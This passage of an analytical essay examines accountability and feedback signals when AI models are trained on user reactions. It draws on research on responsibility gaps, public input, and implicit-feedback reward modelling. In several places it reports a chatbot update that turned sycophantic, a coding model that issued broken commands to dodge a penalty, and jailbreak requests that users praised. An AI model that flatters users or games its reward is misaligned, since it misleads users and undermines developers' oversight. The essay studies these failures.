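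Surveying a better sample would not help if the question were too vague. Almost everyone wants an AI to be respectful, but people may disagree about whether it is respectful to tell a grieving user that their plan is a mistake. The broad agreement in Anthropic's study may therefore be partly because the statements were general. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people can agree on a principle but differ on how to apply it, and they suggest showing participants examples of a model's behavior.

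OpenAI's participants did judge examples, but this made them more likely to overlook large-scale effects. A person ranking four answers to one political question isn't considering what would happen if a million people received tailored political messages. OpenAI gave this as a reason to seek further deliberation and expert advice before making larger changes. Participants could also have considered such effects if someone had explained them. People in neither study discussed the issues with each other, and researchers at both companies suggest deliberation as a possible improvement. Deliberation would cost more per person, so the groups would probably be smaller.

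### Whether any scheme has bound a company

None of these schemes has bound an AI developer. Anthropic's public model was experimental, and the researchers compared it with a model trained on the company's existing constitution. OpenAI kept the right to reject proposals and used it. eBay can ignore any complaint submitted through its new form. By Coyne's test, the participants supplied evidence but did not exercise authority, even where the sample was good.

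One reply is that developers need some power to refuse what the public chooses. A public vote might call for something illegal, impossible or dangerous to people who had no part in the vote, and the company will have to deal with the consequences. But this justifies a limited veto with stated reasons, not a general right to pick the results the company likes. A company could promise in advance to adopt every proposal that passes a set threshold and to explain any exception publicly.

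Publishing the results also puts some pressure on a company. Anthropic's partners and OpenAI both released their participants' responses, so outsiders can check where a company departed from them. This makes it harder for a company to claim public support falsely, but it doesn't force the company to change its model.

Community Notes comes closest to a binding arrangement. A published formula combines raters' judgments to determine which notes appear. X also publishes the ratings, so researchers like Andreou and Sirivianos can refit the model and compare the results with X's decisions. But X wrote the formula and can change it, and raters have power over the notes attached to posts, not over how the company trains its AI models.

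The surveys also left out the most important decision in training on reactions. Anthropic's participants voted on how an AI should behave, and OpenAI's participants ranked model answers. Neither company asked them whether it should train on thumbs-ups, how much a return visit should count, or what should happen when a model that breaks the public's rules wins an A/B test. A company could adopt every principle the public wrote and still let users' reactions outweigh them in the reward.

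## The view that no one is the overseer

The overseer could be the developer, the users or a representative public, but there may also be no overseer. Training on user reactions divides the work into such small parts that everyone who took part can truthfully deny having chosen the model's behavior.

The needless goodbyes in Meta's heart experiment are a good example, because nobody involved wanted the chatbot to say goodbye at odd moments. Users left hearts as they ended their conversations, researchers chose hearts as a signal, and somebody set the weight at 0.3. About 100,000 of the million training examples had a heart, so removing any one of them would have left the chatbot practically unchanged. Whoever set the weight had far more influence, but the number 0.3 has nothing to do with goodbyes.

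If annotators had rewarded goodbyes because they were following written guidelines, the behavior could be traced to the person who wrote the guidelines. But the heart reactions came from many users who were doing something other than training a model. Composer's broken commands and the flattery in OpenAI's HH update were also side effects of decisions that each seemed sensible. On this view, no one oversaw these outcomes, just as no one designs the traffic jam that forms when many drivers choose the same road.

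### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

This problem is usually called the responsibility gap, after a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. *The responsibility gap* starts from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be free to act differently. Ordinary machines fit this principle because the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating instructions. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because no buyer expects that.

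Matthias then argues from five premises that learning machines no longer fit this account of responsibility. The first is that programmers lose control of the finished product. They write every line of a conventional program and can find the faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers they can't read this way, so they have to test its behavior. This is true both of a chatbot trained on users' heart reactions and of one trained only on annotators' ratings.

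Some of the control that programmers lose also passes to the machine's surroundings. Matthias imagines an elevator system that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer never programmed the delay, and the other passengers only wanted to get to their floors. Training on user reactions fits this account well, although users influence a chatbot only through a reward that the developer designed.

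According to Matthias, useful machines must also learn while they are working, which means learning by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable. The elevator learns this way, but the chatbots and coding assistants described so far do not. Meta compared finished versions before choosing the best, and even Cursor, with its five-hour cycle, tests each version before it goes live, so somebody has a chance to refuse every release.

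Matthias's next premise is that people often can't supervise the machine as it runs, because it is too fast, has information they lack, or would cost too much to watch. Nobody can check all of a chatbot's answers before users see them, but Cursor's engineers noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits without having to read every session. Matthias gives little weight to such statistics, since knowing that 97 percent of elevators run almost perfectly doesn't rule out a particular failure. That objection is fair if the harm is one long wait for an elevator, but much weaker for a habit like flattery, which is a pattern across many conversations and therefore visible in statistics.

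Finally, Matthias holds that society can't do without learning machines, because simpler ones can't handle tasks like planetary exploration and medical diagnosis. If so, we must either blame people unjustly or accept harms for which nobody is responsible. But chatbots can work without training on reactions, so a company that can't predict what reactions will teach its model can leave them out. Meta had a working chatbot that gave hearts no weight, and OpenAI withdrew HH within days.

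### Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability

It can also happen that many people had control but none of them takes responsibility. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of technology and ethics, described four barriers to accountability that make this more likely in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies them to machine learning.

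The best-known argument for this view is the *problem of many hands*. So many people contribute to a complex system that the people whose actions led most directly to a harm may not have made the decisions behind it. For a chatbot trained on heart reactions, different people may design the button, choose which clicks to log, build the reward model, set the weights, run the A/B test and approve the release, and many users press the button. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, adds that the contributions are spread over time and that some people don't know they are supplying data. Without good records, nobody can reconstruct who did what.

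A developer can overcome much of this difficulty. Meta's researchers could connect the goodbyes to the heart score because they had trained versions of the model with different weights on that score. Users and journalists can't repeat that experiment, so the problem of many hands mostly prevents people outside the company from seeing who is responsible.

Developers can also excuse a harm as a *bug*, on the grounds that all software has bugs. Machine learning makes the excuse more plausible because even a good model makes errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumors with 94 percent accuracy, whose engineers could dismiss each missed tumor as an expected error. But people chose the system and decided that 94 percent was good enough. What counts as unavoidable also changes as methods improve. Flattery might have passed for a bug before anyone knew how to test for it, but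 by 2025 OpenAI could have tested for it.

The third barrier is the *computer as scapegoat*. People blame the machine because it was the immediate cause of the harm, and then stop looking for the people responsible. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The statement "the model became too eager to please" describes HH correctly but leaves out the people who rewarded it for pleasing users.

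Nissenbaum called the last barrier *ownership without liability*. Software companies claim strong rights over their products while disclaiming responsibility for them in their terms of service. Cooper and colleagues note that companies also treat the data passing through their servers as their own, and refuse outside audits to protect trade secrets. A company can therefore own the record of users' reactions and keep secret how much each one counted. Without OpenAI's weights, for example, outsiders can't work out how much the thumbs data contributed to HH's flattery.

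### When users or the model take the blame

Cooper and colleagues warn that companies can also use "the human user as scapegoat", and give the example of Tesla and accidents involving its Autopilot. In a footnote, they extend the warning to people who help design a system, who may be blamed for a harm they suffered.

Users whose reactions train a model are especially easy to blame, because a company can say that it only gave them what they asked for. Han and colleagues called the reward "defined by users, not by researchers". They were not writing about blame, but a company could use the same words as a defense. OpenAI did not defend itself this way after HH.

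Some users may deserve part of the blame. In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and shut it down after exchanges with users led it to post racist and misogynistic comments. Coeckelbergh cites an analysis that holds mainly Tay's designers, developers and deployers responsible, but he doubts that the users were much less responsible. Users' blame should depend on what they knew. Someone who fed Tay abuse to see it repeated could foresee the result, but someone who puts a heart on a kind message has no idea that this may train the model to give a stranger an odd goodbye.

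Blaming users is related to a pattern that Elish (2019) found in accidents with automated systems. The public focused on the human operator, who knew little about the system and had limited control over it. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the rest.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) argues that when advanced AI fails, people now blame the model, which shields those who shaped it. The model's judgment comes from the people who produced its data, ranked its outputs, wrote its principles and set the thresholds for its tests, yet the failure is explained by saying that the model has "gone rogue". Singhal finds this way of thinking in developers' safety policies and in a California law, which describe failures as a model deceiving its developer or escaping control. One flaw in the rankings can affect every copy of the model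 at once, so a report that describes only the model's behavior may leave the cause of many failures uncorrected.

Singhal's evidence is about how these documents define failure, and doesn't show whom people blame. After HH, many people called the model a flatterer, but they expected OpenAI to fix it. Singhal accepts that the model takes the blame "in explanation if not in law", and proposes that incident reports also identify who made the decisions. For HH, such a report would name the people who set the weight on thumbs-ups and those who approved the launch despite the staff's unease. The users who pressed the button would also be among the many hands, but Singhal would judge everyone by their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene, and the users had little of all three.

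### Blame, answerability and control

The phrase "responsibility gap" covers several problems. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes harms for which nobody deserves blame, cases in which people can't explain their decisions to one another, and cases in which a public body can't explain its decisions to citizens. The fourth gap, in "active responsibility", arises when the people who make or use a system don't recognize their duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfill it. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) describes a gap in control, which arises when a machine acts on its own but can't respond to moral reasons as something with that much influence should.

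According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, someone deserves blame only if they are capable of moral judgment, caused the harm, and knew or should have known that the act was wrong or would do harm. An ordinary user who leaves a heart doesn't meet the knowledge condition and barely meets the causation condition. An engineer who sets a weight meets both if warnings were available. Training on reactions therefore widens the gap in blame only for behavior that nobody at the company could reasonably have expected.

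It damages answerability more, the ability to give reasons to the people affected. A developer can ask an annotator to explain a rating, and can point to a written rule when a user complains about a refusal. If a user asks why the chatbot praised a terrible business plan, the developer may only be able to say that similar answers had been popular. That explains the cause but gives no reason for treating this person that way. The problem is worst when people rely on a chatbot for advice. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) argues that users feel a counselor has understood them, although no human is straightforwardly answerable for what the chatbot tells them.

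Answerability can fail inside a company too. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci particularly worry about engineers who don't discuss the purpose of their work with one another. The people who approved the launch couldn't have answered the staff's warnings about HH's sycophancy if those warnings never reached them.

Cooper and colleagues ask who must answer, for what and to whom. They take this framework from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a "forum" that can demand explanations, pass judgment and perhaps impose penalties. The actor may be whoever is best able to explain or pay, even if they are not at fault. For a model trained on user reactions, the actor is the developer, who should answer for manipulation and lost privacy as well as physical injury. The forum should include the people harmed and those who speak for them, such as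 lawyers, journalists and public agencies.

It can be hard to tell who has been harmed. On prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, the versions of Meta's chatbot trained on users' heart reactions did slightly worse than the baseline. If that difference is real, roughly one in ten of their unsafe answers would not have occurred without the hearts, but nobody can tell which ones. A developer accountable only to people who can prove that the hearts caused their harm may never be accountable to anyone, so it should also be accountable to everyone whose risk it raised.

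Control over the model depends on how the company runs the training. Composer could change a programmer's files, but it could not judge that issuing a broken command to avoid a penalty was wrong. Cursor's engineers had to make that judgment by monitoring the model and changing its reward. If they had released each update without looking at the results, control over the model would have weakened with every cycle.

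### Choosing to run an unpredictable process

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that autonomous machines create any gaps in blame. They hold that harm by such a machine is either an accident for which nobody deserves blame, or indirectly the fault of people such as its designers, manufacturer or regulators. Their later paper compares these people to someone who is too drunk to control their actions but could have prevented the harm while sober. Similarly, engineers may be unable to predict how training on a million heart reactions will change a chatbot, but they can decide whether to train on them, how much weight to give them and what to test before release.

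Matthias partly concedes this. He allows in a footnote that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a system without a proper warning, but he considers that a separate question. That question is central when a model is trained on user reactions, because the developer decides whether to release each new version. A company could meet more of Matthias's premises by letting the model learn continuously and releasing every update without reviewing it, but it would have chosen to give up control.

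Indirect blame still requires that someone could have foreseen the danger and avoided it without unreasonable sacrifice. The philosophers Simpson and Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. We accept that nobody is to blame, and Simpson and Müller think we can accept the same for AI if the risks are as low as feasible and fairly shared. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that bridge builders have established standards of care, whereas people still disagree about what reasonable care with AI would be.

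Nobody has established how much weight on heart reactions is too much in training, so the first team to find in a test that its model says goodbye needlessly may have done nothing wrong. A team that has read about this problem and gives hearts the same weight without checking for it has less of an excuse. Matthias is right that some surprising outputs may be nobody's fault, but developers can't keep using the same surprise as an excuse.

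### Answering without being to blame

Matthias says early on that he will rarely need to separate moral responsibility from legal responsibility, including liability, and his conclusion depends on treating them together. Even if it is unjust to condemn engineers for something they could not control, their company may still have to explain what happened or pay for the damage.

Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for a range of harms, meaning that a party must compensate victims even if nobody proves it was at fault. They would place this liability on those best able to prevent the harm, which would give them a strong reason to take care. Otherwise, victims bear losses that everyone else attributes to bad luck. For a model trained on reactions, the developer is best placed to prevent harm because, unlike users, it can change the weights.

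Different people can also bear different parts of the responsibility. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* suggests that after a wrongful attack, the company that designed the weapon might compensate the victims while the commander's career suffers. Similarly, an AI company might compensate the people its chatbot harms, the manager who approved the launch might lose the power to approve others, and the engineers might only have to explain fully what they did.

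People can also volunteer to take responsibility. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* takes up the philosopher John Danaher's idea of "responsibilization", in which people accept responsibility for a hard choice instead of passing it on. In the article's version, they do so even where a responsibility gap exists. Before release, an engineer could accept responsibility for whatever a chatbot trained on users' heart reactions does. This would give users someone to question, but it would help little if the engineer couldn't stop the release.

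Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on new legal rules alone. A company can pay compensation, treat it as a business expense and still be unable to explain why its chatbot flatters people. To close the gap in answerability, someone must keep records of the decisions behind each version and be obliged to answer for them.

### Companies as responsible groups

Sometimes every employee has a good excuse, yet it seems wrong to let the company off. Suppose that three reviewers assess a model, and the company's rule is to release it if most of them find it capable, most find it honest and most find it safe:

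| Reviewer | Capable? | Honest? | Safe? | Would release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The model passes each test by two votes to one, so the company releases it even though all three reviewers would have held it back. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks report that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use the possibility of such results to argue that an organization can act in its own right. The philosopher David Copp considers cases in which every member has an excuse or a justification. Copp finds it implausible that nobody is to blame in these cases, and concludes that the organization is to blame.

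*Responsibility Voids and Cooperation* disputes part of this. It argues that if a group's members each reason as individuals, and do so reasonably, the group can't be to blame when none of them is, even if the result is tragic. It treats people who reason together as a team as a separate case, and a company's staff are supposed to work as a team. Either way, a company can examine its release rule and change it, as OpenAI did when it promised to let behavior problems block a launch.

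The users who leave hearts have no such rule and nobody to speak for them, so they can't be collectively responsible the way a company can. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* points out that assigning responsibility also becomes harder when the key people don't belong to one well-integrated organization. This could happen if one company built a model, a second trained it on reactions and a third offered it to the public. Each might blame the others unless they had agreed beforehand who was responsible for what.

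Matthias now places more emphasis on powerful companies. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he argued that closing the gap means confronting technology giants such as Apple and Google, along with wealthy people who "can afford to ignore every rule". People who ignore the rules have control, which the engineers in his original argument lacked.

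## Whether reactions show what people want

Users can oversee a model through their reactions only if the reactions show what they want. If people mostly leave a heart because a conversation is ending, a company that trains on hearts isn't carrying out its users' wishes, even if many users leave one. The company would still choose the signal and its weight, but the signal would be a bad measure of what users want. Even if a representative public had written the rules, the company couldn't rely on thumbs-ups to settle the details unless they showed which answers people preferred.

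Reactions can mislead a developer about what people want. The people who react may differ from those who don't. They may react at moments that have little to do with the quality of the answer, or their reaction may not mean that they want more answers like it. A developer can correct some of these errors with statistics, but for others it has to ask people directly or check how things turned out for them.

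### Who reacts

Few users give reactions. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and in Meta's heart experiment one message in a thousand received a heart. A small sample can still show what users want, but only if the people who react resemble those who don't.

Suppose 1,000 people see a plain answer and another 1,000 see a gushing one. The plain answer satisfies 800 people, of whom 1 percent leave a heart. The gushing answer satisfies 500, of whom 4 percent do. The gushing answer gets 20 hearts and the plain one 8, so a reward model trained on hearts will score the gushing answer higher even though it satisfied fewer people.

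Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a statistical correction called ImplicitRM. Several of them work for the social media company Xiaohongshu. Their main example is a user who copies an answer, which suggests that the answer was useful. A user who doesn't copy it may have disliked it, or may have liked it and had no reason to copy it. The method therefore treats each observation as a product:

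$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

$Y$ is 1 if the user copied the answer and 0 if not. $Y^*$ is 1 if the answer satisfied the user, and $T$ is 1 if the user was in a position to react, meaning they would have copied a satisfying answer. The company sees only $Y$. A copied answer must have $Y^* = 1$ and $T = 1$, but an uncopied one could have any of the other three combinations of $Y^*$ and $T$.

ImplicitRM trains one network to estimate $s$, the probability that an answer satisfies the user, and another to estimate $a$, the probability that the user is in a position to react. It then works out how likely each group is when the user hasn't copied the answer. The table shows the results for two invented cases. In both, $s$ is 0.6, but people asking factual questions often copy answers ($a = 0.8$) and people chatting casually rarely do ($a = 0.1$).

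| Group, if the user did not copy | Probability | Factual question | Casual chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied, would have copied a good answer | $(1-s)a/(1-sa)$ | 62% | 4% |
| Satisfied, but not inclined to copy | $s(1-a)/(1-sa)$ | 23% | 57% |
| Dissatisfied, and not inclined to copy | $(1-s)(1-a)/(1-sa)$ | 15% | 38% |

A simple classifier would count both uncopied answers as failures. ImplicitRM gives each answer a weight $w$, which is 1 if the user copied it and otherwise the probability that the user was satisfied anyway. The reward model then learns by making this loss as small as possible, on average, across all answers:

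$$L = -\big[\, w \log s + (1 - w) \log(1 - s) \big]$$

An uncopied answer in a casual chat therefore counts as 57 percent success and 43 percent failure, while an uncopied answer to a factual question counts as 23 percent success. The second network learns $a$ from a similar loss, and the method updates both estimates during training.

Wang and colleagues prove that this loss equals, on average, the one a company would get if it knew how satisfied everyone was. The proof relies on the strong assumption that the estimated group probabilities are correct. If users copy 6 percent of a certain kind of answer, 60 percent of users might be satisfied, with 10 percent of those copying it, or 10 percent might be satisfied, with 60 percent of those copying it. Records of copying fit both explanations equally well, so the company needs other information to choose between them.

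The method also assumes that people copy only answers they like. Wang and colleagues built this assumption into their test, which simulated which answers users would copy from three public collections of rated answers. They report that ImplicitRM produced accurate reward models and improved the chatbots trained with them. But real users may copy an answer to show a friend how bad it is, and Meta's users left hearts as they said goodbye. ImplicitRM can account for satisfied people who don't react, but not for reactions that don't indicate satisfaction.

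Another option is to use behavior that everyone produces, such as mouse movement and gaze. Chang and colleagues paid participants to question two chatbots side by side about topics from Wikipedia and state which answer they preferred. About ten times a second, their website recorded the position of the mouse and, through a webcam, where the person was looking. Reward models given only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55 percent of the time, regardless of the model's size, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64 percent. The mouse data helped more than the gaze data, partly because people have to scroll through long answers.

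These signals don't depend on who bothers to press a button, but the improvement is modest and the final dataset covers only 59 people. The word "secretly" in the paper's title also points to the objection that ordinary users whose mouse movements trained a model would be even less aware of judging it than users who leave a heart. The study's participants, by contrast, had agreed to the tracking.

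### When people react

Nie and colleagues built seven versions of the model for Meta's AI characters between January 2024 and the public launch that July, and eight more afterwards. The main reward came from annotators' comparisons, but the team also tested predictors of five user signals, including thumbs-ups and continued conversations, in a supporting role.

The process worked well by the company's own measure. Version 11 raised the breadth of engagement by 4.5 percent and its depth by 18.2 percent over the version it replaced, and version 14 raised them by 8.8 and 11.2 percent. The largest gain in depth for any version was 19.4 percent. Part of the growth came from new features, such as characters that sent pictures without being asked. The team also gained 10.6 percent in depth by training on conversations with the latest version instead of earlier versions.

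The team found four biases that made the predictors of user reactions unfit to serve directly as a reward. The predictors had also looked useful at first, because in a small study their scores for thumbs-ups and continued conversations mostly agreed with the annotator-trained reward model and rose from version 7 to version 12.

Two of these have come up already: users seldom reward clarifying questions, and the balance of reactions differs between kinds of conversation. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night. Nie and colleagues compare the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy, and it also resembles the needless goodbyes in the heart experiment. Finally, the predictors relied too much on how pleased the user already seemed. A user who has just written "haha, I love this" is likely to leave a thumbs-up whatever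 the next reply contains, so a model can predict the thumbs-up well without learning anything about the reply.

Version 12 is harder to interpret. It lowered depth, although the reward model had strongly preferred it on conversations with the public, and raised breadth by only 0.05 percent. On conversations from internal testing, the reward model preferred it just 43.7 percent of the time. The team's main explanation is that the version had overfitted, meaning it had learned to score well with the reward model in ways that didn't carry over to real users. The team also cites its failure as a reason to keep predictors of reactions out of reinforcement learning. But the paper doesn't show how much those predictors contributed to the failure, so the four biases are better evidence against them than version 12.

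Higher engagement came with two changes that most users would presumably want. Needless refusals in conversations with the public fell from over 20 percent in the first version to under 5 percent in the last. Characters broke their creators' instructions in 5.8 percent of test replies by version 8, down from 26.6 percent in version 2. But version 7 scored 66.6 percent on a programming test, compared with 86.0 percent for the Llama model it was built from. People who come to chat with a fictional character may not mind weaker programming, and their engagement would give the company little reason to notice it.

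### Praise and complaints in chat logs

Users also react in words, and their words can show a company what was wrong with an answer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The conversations came from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. Late in a conversation, more than half of users' messages contained feedback on the previous answer, nearly all of it negative.

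Users rarely gave praise, and the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic, on average, than requests chosen at random. In LMSYS, many were "jailbreaks", attempts to talk a chatbot into breaking its rules, and users praised the chatbot for complying. But in WildChat, the praised answers tended to follow clear and demanding requests. A company that rewarded its model for every praised answer would therefore reward harmful answers as well as good answers to hard questions.

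Liu and colleagues then tried to learn from complaints. They took requests that had led to complaints and had GPT-4o mini, a stronger model than those in most of the original chats, write new answers. It wrote some answers using the complaint and others without it. A reward model preferred the answer based on the complaint only 19 percent of the time, and only 48 percent of the time even when the reward model was also given the complaint.

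Training on these answers gave mixed results. The researchers trained two small models, each on answers from both sources of chats, and had GPT-4 score them on two tests. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, training on complaint-based answers led to higher scores than training on answers written from scratch in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, it led to lower scores in all four. In the worst case, the model scored 31.8 with complaint-based answers and 51.7 with answers written from scratch. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to supply what earlier users forgot to mention may become worse at following a request that is already clear.

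Some of the noise came from using GPT-4o mini to find feedback, rather than from the users. In full conversations, the model found only 36 percent of the feedback that the researchers had marked by hand, and 39 percent of the passages it flagged were not feedback.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the complaints were useful and the evaluation was at fault. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions. In one example, a command meant to delete only inactive users' accounts deletes everyone's. They had two models repair the answers, with and without simulated feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86 percent of the errors without feedback and 96 percent with feedback that explained the solution. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 43 percent without feedback and 78 percent with it.

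The kind of feedback also affected how much it helped. On a sample of the same errors, explaining the solution raised Qwen's success rate by 32 percentage points, and describing the problem raised it by 17. Saying only that the answer was wrong, which is about as informative as a thumbs-down, raised it by 10.

For complaints from real conversations, feedback raised the share of answers that fixed the problem from 70 to 89 percent for Gemini and from 26 to 53 percent for Qwen. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged the answers side by side. When only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose it 34 percent of the time for Gemini and 54 percent for Qwen. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that answers written without feedback contained more changes of style and fewer of substance, and that the judge favored style. They suspect that models fail to recognize a correction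 for the same reason they couldn't make it themselves.

This is a good explanation of why Liu's reward model preferred answers written from scratch, but it doesn't settle whether training on complaints works. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model. GPT-4 also gave Liu's complaint-trained models higher scores on MT-Bench, so GPT-4's scores could reflect the benefit in some cases. For real complaints, the evidence that an answer was "fixed" is weak. A model judged whether each new answer had done what the user asked, which favors answers written with access to the user's words. Human checkers agreed with its verdicts on real complaints only a little more than chance would predict, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 for planted errors.

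The two papers are compatible if a complaint is a good guide to the answer it is about but a poor guide to what other people want. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort the real complaints, and it classified only 48 percent as ones that should affect the answer for everyone who asks the same question. In one of the others, a user asked for a pasta recipe and then objected that it should be vegan. The user wasn't mistaken, but a chatbot that learned from the objection would give vegan recipes to people who wanted meat.

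### A better essay and a lower rating

People can also react honestly, at the right moment, and still misjudge what helped them. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) tested this at Microsoft Research in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. They recruited 297 adults in the United States to write two briefs with a chatbot based on GPT-5.3, one on whether a city should give its employees a four-day week and one on how a company should introduce hybrid work. Writers received a £20 bonus for each brief ranked in the top five.

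The researchers randomly assigned 153 participants to a version of the assistant that slowed them down on the first brief. Before drafting, it asked for the message, the intended reader and the result they wanted, then offered choices about how to divide the task. The other 144 used an ordinary chatbot beside the same document editor. Everyone used the ordinary chatbot for the second brief.

| First brief | With questions | Ordinary chatbot |
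|---|---|---|
| Quality, from 1 to 4 | 0.09 points higher | |
| Helpfulness of the AI, from 1 to 5 | 0.34 points lower | |
| Mental load, from 1 to 10 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Average time | 28 minutes | 16 minutes |

A language model scored the quality of the briefs. The difference of 0.09 points is small, about 0.29 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.16 points. Human raters scored 107 of the briefs, and their scores showed a larger advantage of 0.44 points. On the second brief, the group that had answered the questions still scored 0.07 points higher, even though they no longer had the extra help and spent no more time than the others. They also wrote clearer requests to the chatbot. In a survey three days later, 65 percent of this group could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 46 percent of the control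 group, but only about half of the participants responded.

A company that chose between the two assistants by their ratings would have dropped the one that led to better work. The ratings weren't necessarily wrong. Participants who used it spent almost 12 extra minutes on a slightly better brief, and someone with a deadline could reasonably call that unhelpful. But participants couldn't rate the improvement itself, because each wrote the first brief with only one version and never saw what they would have written with the other.

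Participants' behavior wasn't a reliable guide either. Despite the bonus, 40 percent of them pasted much of the task description into the chatbot for the second brief instead of explaining what they wanted. They may have cared more about finishing than about producing a good brief. If so, the easier assistant served them better, and the researchers' score measured what an employer would want.

The researchers didn't register the study's analysis in advance, and the model's scores for the briefs agreed only moderately with those of human raters. But the human raters found the same advantage, so a bias in the model's scoring is unlikely to explain it.

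Likes may also reflect a pleasant experience more than a lasting benefit. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), participants wrote letters or reflections about gratitude with suggestions from an AI. Among the 110 who rated at least one suggestion, those who gave a larger share of likes tended to report a better experience (a correlation of 0.33). The researchers found no significant link between likes and changes in well-being, but participants liked about 86 percent of the suggestions they rated, and with so little variation a link would be hard to detect.

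A sycophantic assistant doesn't always lead to worse work. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared sycophantic writing assistants with an objective one. People's writing improved in every group, by 0.24 points out of 5 with the most sycophantic assistant and 0.34 with the objective one. After adjusting for how well people wrote at the start, the final texts did not differ significantly. The estimates are uncertain, but if the work is equally good, the assistant's manner is a matter of taste, and users' reactions are a reasonable way to learn what they prefer.

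### What people do and what they say they want

Economists distinguish "revealed" preferences, which they infer from what people do, from "stated" preferences, which people report. Companies that run recommender systems have mostly relied on revealed preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares these companies to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest who emptied the bowl may have hoped the host would take it away.

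In their mathematical model, a company that sincerely wants to make users happy can make them less happy. Each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. If the current item is tempting enough, the impulsive side goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the considered side decides whether to continue. The considered side gets a value of $\bar v$ from each item until it has had enough, and each item takes up time worth $W$. After any item, the considered side still wants more with probability $q$, and the impulsive side continues with probability $p$, whatever the considered side wants.

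An average session then contains $1/(1-q)$ items that the user wants, followed by $p/(1-p)$ that they don't. The average length $N$ of a session and its value $U$ to the user are:

$$N = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad U = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{p}{1-p}\,W$$

Suppose that $q$ is 0.9, $p$ is 0.5, $\bar v$ is 1.5 and $W$ is 1. The user looks at 11 items, wants 10 of them, and gains 4 units of value. If the platform makes its items more tempting, so that $p$ rises to 0.8, the session grows to 14 items but its value falls to 1. If the platform instead offers items that hold the user's interest for longer, so that the user wants 13, the session also grows to 14 items but its value rises to 5.5. An A/B test that counted items would score both changes the same.

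If $p$ reaches 0.9, the user looks at 19 items and loses 4 units of value. The user's considered side can foresee this loss, so the user stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. A company that measured only session length would see steady success until users left.

Meta's measure of depth has the same limitation. A gain of 19.4 percent could come from characters that people were glad to talk to or found hard to leave. The problem is probably smaller for a coding assistant, because programmers usually arrive with a task and leave when they finish it. The model's assumption that only the considered side knows what the user wants is also open to question. Someone who planned to chat for ten minutes and stayed for an hour may be happy about it.

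Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared behavior with stated preferences on Twitter. Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten posts Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts that user followed. Participants rated all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

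Overall, users slightly preferred the posts that Twitter's ranking had chosen, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political posts, they preferred the most recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The political posts that the ranking chose were angrier by 0.75 standard deviations. In Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the site with the ranking than without it. Engagement was therefore a slightly useful guide to what people wanted overall but a misleading one for political posts, and Twitter could not have discovered this by measuring time spent on the site.

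Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's roughly 20 posts by what that person had said they wanted. The new top ten were less angry and partisan than the ten Twitter's ranking chose, but mainly because they included fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The posts people say they want may therefore be just as partisan as the ones they react to.

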